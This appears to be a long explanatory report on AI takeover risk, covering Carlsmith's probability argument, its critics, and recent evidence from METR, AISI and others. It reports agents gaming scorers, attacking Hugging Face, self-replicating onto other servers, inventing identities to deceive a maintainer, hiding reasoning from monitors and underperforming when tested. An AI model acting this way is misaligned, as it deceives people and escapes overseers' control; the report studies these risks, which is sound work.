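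| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
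| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and in a May 2022 note he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Intelligence, power and incentives

The report starts from the argument that intelligence made humans dominant, so creating something more intelligent is dangerous. A common objection is that intelligence is not power. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, as Carlsmith concedes, but they never controlled what happened to mice. A person alone in the wild, without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations, might do worse than a chimpanzee. Human power comes largely from culture, technology and organisation, which a new system would not automatically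 have.

The objection is strong against the claim that a sufficiently clever machine could do anything, but weaker against Carlsmith's first premise, which is about specific tasks that bring power. AI systems can also use human technology and learn from human writing, so they wouldn't have to build a civilisation from nothing. How much power they could gain from a weak starting position matters more for the fifth premise.

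The 65% figure for the first premise now looks low, given this autumn's mathematical results and the growth in time horizons. The second premise also looks more likely than it did in 2021. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting it was that companies might need only collections of specialised tools that don't plan, but the leading developers now sell agents.

Another objection is that incentives favour safe systems. Customers don't want to buy a product that might turn against them, and a company that sold one would face lawsuits and regulators and might endanger its own staff. These pressures are one reason Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40%.

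The reply is that people may want safe systems and still build dangerous ones. Carlsmith writes that if people only know how to make flammable tables, there are incentives to make them, even though customers would prefer fireproof ones. Making a system safe may also take more time or reduce its performance, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage, and most of the harm from a takeover would fall on people who were neither the company's owners nor its customers. Gray Swan's tests give some support to both sides. The best model hardly ever cheated, but companies had also released models that cheated in more than half of their runs.

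### Whether AI systems would seek power by default

The third and fourth premises rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system can't cure cancer or make money if someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. The argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek that much power.

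Experiments provide evidence that training can produce unintended goals. A system rewarded for keeping tomatoes visibly watered learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these results but notes that the systems were very simple and their goals far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

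Language models also understand instructions much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could run medical trials on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is decent evidence against the fear that AI would follow every instruction literally, with disastrous results. It is weaker evidence about propensity, because a system can know what people consider right without being motivated by it. Carlsmith's example is a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and learning what "good" means wouldn't change its goal.

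Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, shows roughly that keeping options open helps with most possible goals. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in one of five states, one of which is being shut down. If its preferences are random, there is a four in five chance that it prefers some other state to shutdown.

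Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", where the agent can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are four others, the same reasoning gives a 20 in 24 chance that the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland. If the theorem predicts how real systems behave, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If real systems would avoid Dreamland despite its many states, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. Thorstad adds that training doesn't produce preferences at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a well-brought-up passer-by likely to harm her.

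These objections defeat the claim that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone. But Thorstad argues against the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use do so. With many developers, some of them careless, this weaker condition is easier to meet.

In 2025, Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism, writing that the earlier report left instrumental convergence too vague. Whether an AI system would attempt a takeover also depends on its other motives, its chance of success and its alternatives. These matter less if a takeover would be very easy, because the system would run little risk of failure and could choose a method compatible with its other values. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough. The strength of the argument that AI systems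 would attempt a takeover therefore depends partly on how capable they are of carrying one out.

### Whether society would respond

Carlsmith doesn't assume that a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to a takeover. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and most countries have avoided human cloning. After a serious AI failure, governments might ban some systems and tighten the rules for others. That is one reason Carlsmith puts the fifth premise at only 40%.

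Swoboda and colleagues examine a stronger version of this objection, which holds that people would have many chances to intervene. They could decline to build a superintelligence; the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". They could also keep it away from weapons, refuse to automate the whole economy or, if all else failed, turn it off.

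Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later chances would be of little use, because a superintelligence would have anticipated them. It could hide backup copies, hack into systems it had been shut out of, and make itself so essential to power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great harm. People could use the earlier chances only if they recognised the danger in time and cooperated. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but no leading company took part in the pause.

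The part about later chances applies only to a superintelligence. Carlsmith's systems need to outperform the best people at only some tasks, and they might well lose to governments and companies that have their own AI. For such systems, the speed of progress matters a great deal. People can learn from small failures if capabilities rise gradually, but they may have months instead of decades if AI speeds up AI research. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over would also give them no such failures to learn from.

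Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect a slower process. According to an Aalborg University course page, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

Slow adoption would make a takeover harder in one important way, because a system can't seize automated factories and weapons that nobody has built. But the most capable systems exist inside AI companies long before the rest of the economy adapts to them. Slow productivity growth is therefore only weak evidence that such a system couldn't do much harm with the computers and money it could reach.

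The sixth premise is the least disputed. Some philosophers would welcome wiser successors to humanity, and Carlsmith agrees that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right. The objection to a takeover is that it would force this outcome on people before they understood it.

### Multiplying the steps

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Someone who never gives a claim more than 90% will get at most 53% from six steps (0.9⁶) and 28% from twelve (0.9¹²), however strong the evidence. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and got nearly the same answer as with six (65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%), but he acknowledges that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

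It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The 40% for the fifth premise applies to a world where companies have released power-seeking systems and these have done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who judges it from today's calmer conditions will probably set it too low. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise were false, for example if a scientist built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

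The opposite framing can exaggerate the danger just as easily. If the chance of a takeover were 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one from 2026 to 2070 would be 0.99⁴⁴, or 64%. The resulting 36% risk depends on an assumed yearly chance that nobody can check.

Multiplying the probabilities still shows which disagreements matter. Raising the first two premises to 95%, because of what has happened since 2021, lifts the total to about 9% without changing the estimate of whether AI would seek power. Lowering the third from 40% to 5%, as someone persuaded by Thorstad might, brings the total down to about 1%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, so his overall estimate of 5% should not carry much weight by itself.

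Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That figure doesn't directly update his earlier one, because it has no end date and isn't limited to power-seeking. Manx Radio reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considers present models a low risk but puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%.

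### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, reach a far more confident conclusion without multiplying probabilities. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. They argue that developers don't know how to give an AI system specific goals. Developers instead train it until it behaves acceptably, which may add only a superficial tendency to comply. A superintelligence would therefore probably want something other than what its makers intended. In the conflict that followed, it would beat humanity as easily as the best chess programs beat the best human players.

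Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to forecast each step of a takeover, and the chess comparison explains why. Someone watching a grandmaster play a modern program can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares can be unsure how a takeover would happen and still be sure of the result. In Carlsmith's terms, they consider the remaining premises close to certain once someone builds a superintelligence.

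This avoids multiplying many uncertain numbers, but it depends heavily on a few claims. Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Carlsmith agrees that AI motives may be very unlike human ones but disputes that this makes disaster the default. He argues, according to the summary of an essay on the podcast *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the essay among critiques of the book. A system might have strange preferences but never meet a situation in which they lead it to seek power. But developers can't test how a system behaves when it has a real chance to take over without giving it one.

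Chess is also a poor model of the conflict in that both players start with the same pieces. A program that began with a king and two pawns would lose to a competent amateur. A new superintelligence would start with no army, property or legal rights, and it would run on computers that belonged to someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people would willingly give it such advantages because it would be so useful, long before they knew there was a conflict.

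Carlsmith's position is between these two. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already be strengthening computer security and watching for misbehaviour, so Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any one system from becoming able to take over alone. But people would then depend on the AI systems guarding them, and those systems might seek power, separately or together.

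## Evidence on whether current systems could take over

Early this year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not yet at levels that would enable "loss of control". The report uses this term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, which is slightly broader than a takeover. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

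Bengio and colleagues based this judgement on several limitations. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to surprises. They had shown only in laboratory settings that they could keep running against people's wishes, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. A loss of control would also require a system to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world, which no system could do.

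The evidence came mostly from 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's November figures imply that the best public models can now complete tasks that take a person five or six hours, with an 80% success rate. The limitation on long tasks is therefore much weaker than it was in February. We need evidence about agents working inside companies and on other people's computers to judge the other limitations.

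### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest evidence of this kind is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR then asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. These three categories closely match capacity, propensity and opportunity.

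METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A handful of agents might therefore have gone unnoticed for a while, but they would have been easier to find as their numbers grew, and the company could probably have stopped them once it found them.

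METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Examples include rebuilding an existing program and finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. These weaknesses matter more in a takeover attempt than in ordinary work, because the company would be looking for the agents and trying to stop them.

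METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that started a rogue deployment just to get a task done might have no use for it afterwards.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. METR thinks the models it examined would have found it very hard to evade the monitoring, because they had to reason in writing to do hard tasks. That would not apply to later models if they could plan without writing their plans down.

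METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the assessment without the public knowing, and that each could redact its own private information. It also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which is not flattering to them. The report's main limitation now is its age. The models it examined are at least nine months old, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

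### Copying a model to another computer

A rogue deployment would be much harder to shut down if it could spread to computers its developer didn't control. *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, tests the abilities this would require. AISI divided them into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

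None of the five models in the original study posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components. For example, they could start up rented cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies of themselves that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is generous, since a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet it if the attempts were independent.

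A year later, agents could do the whole sequence in a simple setting. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. Among OpenAI's models, the success rate rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures lowers its rate to 15%.

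In one run, the small open-weights model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, and each new copy then attacked the next machine. The chain reached Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

The experiment was easy in important ways. Every server had a deliberate, simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had provided machines with the expensive chips that the model needed. The Claude and GPT models also couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' computers, so they copied a Qwen model instead. An agent that wanted to spread copies of Claude would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, which the experiment didn't test.

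Whether copies would spread depends on how often their attempts to replicate succeed and how fast defenders remove them. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another, while at 81% it needs one or two. The number of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. Even the best agents might not manage that against well-defended machines, but nobody has published a test.

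People could also spread such agents deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as one way humanity could lose control. Someone doing this wouldn't need a leading company's model, since Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 in the experiment.

### HAWK and the ability to find flaws

The July result on HAWK is evidence of much greater skill in one part of hacking. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard because it was meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work of breaking a key from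 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Experts had reviewed the digital signature scheme HAWK for two years without finding a flaw that Claude found in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

This is strong evidence that a model can find weaknesses that the best human specialists miss. It is weaker evidence that a model could break into an organisation, because HAWK was a published mathematical design that nobody had put into use, and Claude could study it for as long as necessary with no defender watching.

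OpenAI considers its models highly capable in this area too. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At first, OpenAI gave only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful cyber abilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most informative evidence comes from an unplanned event in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

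OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

**Ability.** By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next morning they had reached private records and code. They had also broken into a system that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and they later gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This is better evidence of ability than a laboratory test with deliberate flaws, because Hugging Face was a company with real defences.

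The agents were less impressive at working out what they needed. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out the secret answers. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they spent days on ways to deceive it. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could just have submitted the answers. This fits METR's finding in May that agents were better at engineering than at strategic judgement.

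**Scale.** The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work. The agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing risky plans. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that would help the rest. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

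The coordination was far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, then went ahead when none did. The agents also hadn't multiplied on their own, since OpenAI had started them and was paying for their computers. The incident is therefore strong evidence that many agents can organise themselves, but weak evidence that a small group could increase its own numbers.

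It is also the best public evidence on whether such a group would survive an attempt to stop it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some agents detected that they had lost access and waited for it to return.

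However, the behaviour recurred in new agents. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier set of messages on 6 July, after agents overloaded one of its systems. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about 24 hours new agents were communicating again. OpenAI also reports that agents broke into more of its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, a period that METR did not examine.

**Intent.** METR had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and none of METR's findings suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power or avoid being switched off.

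The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Two details are more worrying in relation to power-seeking. Of the 100 agents, 66 also expressed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. They sought access because it might be useful later, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their willingness to do harm evidently depended a good deal on what others were doing, as it did among the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments.

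METR's account has its own weaknesses. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives. The investigators also could not question the internal model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

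Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that words like "rogue" treat software as a person and obscure the real issues. This is a useful warning about intent, since text expressing excitement or loyalty doesn't prove that an agent has feelings or lasting aims. The objection matters less when judging capacity, because the agents could access Hugging Face's servers however one describes their reasoning. One of METR's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

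### Attempts to deceive real people

Later in July, agents also tried to manipulate people outside a company. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Other agents in the same test found and reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind.

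The incident shows that a current model can plan and carry out a deception over several days without being told to deceive anyone. However, AISI had given the agent open internet access, switched off some of the usual safety filters and set a very hard task, which AISI had sometimes misconfigured so that it seemed impossible. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. The plan failed against one careful volunteer, although AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases.

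Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also seen agents leave their test environments during internal testing. Anthropic's later disclosures about real websites add to the evidence that agents overstep their limits.

### Reports about unreleased models

All this evidence may understate what the strongest systems can do. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them.

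Mills's sources also report that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, the main reason METR gave in May for thinking monitoring would work is now weaker.

With this many sources, the concern is unlikely to be invented. But the sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results or descriptions of what happened when the companies lost control. "Difficult to contain" could mean that a model keeps leaving its test environment and engineers keep stopping it, or something much worse. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Neither company denied the report in its published response. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

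METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report give outsiders a little more evidence. METR had seen a good deal of private data when it judged the risk from automated research to be low for the July models. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the report's reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Both reviews concern models from the summer, and neither can confirm or rule out what Mills's sources described in November.

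### Why tests can mislead in both directions

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A model could therefore behave well only because it has detected the test, or have a dangerous ability that it doesn't show.

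Tests can easily miss rare behaviour, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If an agent does something dangerous once in every thousand runs on average, a test with 122 runs, like AISI's, has only an 11% chance of catching it. In a million runs of ordinary use, it would happen about a thousand times.

Public tests also miss unreleased models, which matter most. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model that the company had no plans to make public. Pre-release tests would not have covered either model.

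Alarming results can be just as hard to interpret. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". A model may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction and continue the story. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of this kind when judging whether agents would attempt harmful actions.

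Instructions matter much less for judging an agent's ability than for judging its propensity. Air and colleagues told their agents to copy a model, so the results don't show whether an agent would do it unprompted, but the copies worked. However, the servers were very easy to attack, which limits what the experiment shows about ability. Incidents that nobody staged, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are better evidence of propensity. Even in that case, OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible, so we can't assume that agents doing a company's accounts would behave the same way.

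### Rating the parts of takeover capacity

No system that outsiders have examined appears able to take over, because several necessary abilities are missing from the public evidence. In the ratings below, "shown" means agents have done something in the real world, against real organisations where relevant. "Partly shown" means they have done it only briefly, on a small scale or in easy conditions.

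| Part of takeover capacity | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a plan for months or years | Partly shown | Agents complete some projects that would take people weeks, and kept up the July attack for days |
| Getting money | Not shown | The agents in the July incidents were after access and test results |
| Getting computing power | Partly shown | Agents ran code on other organisations' machines, but OpenAI supplied the computers they ran on |
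| Copying a model to new machines | Partly shown | Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, on undefended servers and with another model's weights |
| Surviving a determined shutdown | Not shown | METR judged in May that agents could not; the July attackers lost access and did not regain it by 13 July |
| Coordinating many copies | Shown | About 1,200 agents shared work and information, though often clumsily |
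| Breaking into computer systems | Shown | Agents reached private data at Hugging Face |
| Deceiving and persuading people | Partly shown | An agent invented identities to press a maintainer, who refused |
| Prevailing over governments, companies and their AI | Not shown | Agents were weak at strategy and at anticipating opponents |
| Controlling factories, vehicles or weapons | Not shown | All the incidents took place on computers |

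The rating for surviving a shutdown matters most, because a system that people can reliably switch off has no time to acquire the other abilities. It is also the rating most likely to be out of date, because METR based it on models from the beginning of the year and agents have since become much better at long tasks. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026. If it gets access to their strongest internal models again, it could test directly whether the models that worry Mills's sources can survive an attempt to shut them down.

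## How near-term harms differ from long-term catastrophic risks

Firms already hire fewer beginners in some occupations, and AI agents already make harmful mistakes. People usually call these near-term harms. They call an AI takeover a long-term risk, and no system that outsiders have examined appears capable of one. These harms and risks differ in several ways besides timing, but labels based on timing blur those differences together, which has caused a good deal of unnecessary disagreement.

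### Six distinctions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that researchers use the terms inconsistently. For example, one career guide defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI has to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four questions:

- **Capability:** does the harm require AI much more advanced than today's?
- **Timing of impact:** do the effects come soon or far in the future?
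- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

Near-term harms and long-term catastrophic risks differ in several ways, each a matter of degree, and these differences don't always go together. Today's systems could have effects that last for generations, for instance by changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases because neither label fits them.

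Reversibility matters too. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that lets AI run its tax system gives up much less if it keeps staff who could run the system themselves than if it dismisses them.

The remaining difference is in the evidence. Researchers can count job losses in payroll records and errors in repeated tests. No AI takeover has happened, so the evidence for that risk consists of arguments, such as Carlsmith's six premises, and early signs, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. A risk without a measured frequency isn't necessarily small. Few people think nuclear war between two nuclear powers is impossible, though it has never happened. But estimates based on arguments are easier to get wrong and harder to correct than estimates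 based on measurements.

An exchange from 2016 shows how the labels cause confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had argued it was dangerous without assuming it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at that stage.

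It is no longer even certain that near-term harms will come before long-term catastrophic risks. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but a shortage of experienced lawyers caused by today's cuts in junior hiring might not appear until the mid-2030s.

### Four cases

The table applies the six distinctions to four cases. In the false report case, an agent tells its user that it has finished a job when it hasn't.

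| | Fewer entry-level jobs | An agent's false report | A small rogue deployment | The school strike in Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Today's | Today's | Today's, probably | Today's |
| Timing of impact | Now, with effects on training for years | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Certainty | The decline is clear, AI's share of it is not | High | Moderate | The deaths are certain, AI's role is disputed |
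| Extremity | Moderate, but for many people | Usually small | Small unless it grows | Grave |
| Reversibility | Firms can hire again, but lost years are hard to make up | Usually easy once someone notices | Easy if the company finds it early | None for the victims |
| Evidence | Payroll and government records | Tests and users' complaints | Company assessments and a few incidents | Leaks, and inquiries that are mostly unpublished |

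The rogue deployment is the hardest to label. It does not require more capable AI than exists today and would probably do little damage, so by most of these measures it is a near-term harm, but people worry that it could become something worse.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

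Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site of the Iranian school as a target. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays these findings, but its headline overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of several causes the officials named.

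Others play down AI's role. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, but it also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

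These accounts could all be true. A person can make the final decision and still depend on a recommendation they had no time to check. Newsweek reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military would have needed about 42 analysts working around the clock to give each target an hour of one analyst's attention. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But officers working from paper files could have made the same mistake if the files were out of date.

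If AI did contribute, this is by far the most serious of the four cases, even though it involved no superintelligence and no AI system with its own aims. Near-term harms aren't necessarily minor.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reasoning is that attention and money are limited, so devoting them to speculative dangers leaves less for real ones.

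Swoboda and colleagues break the charge into four claims: that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist. They find little evidence for any of them. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They concede some trade-offs. A developer who worries mainly about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

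The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated the harms' likelihood and impact.

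Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophes whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The drop did not occur in the third and largest experiment, so the earlier result may well have been chance.

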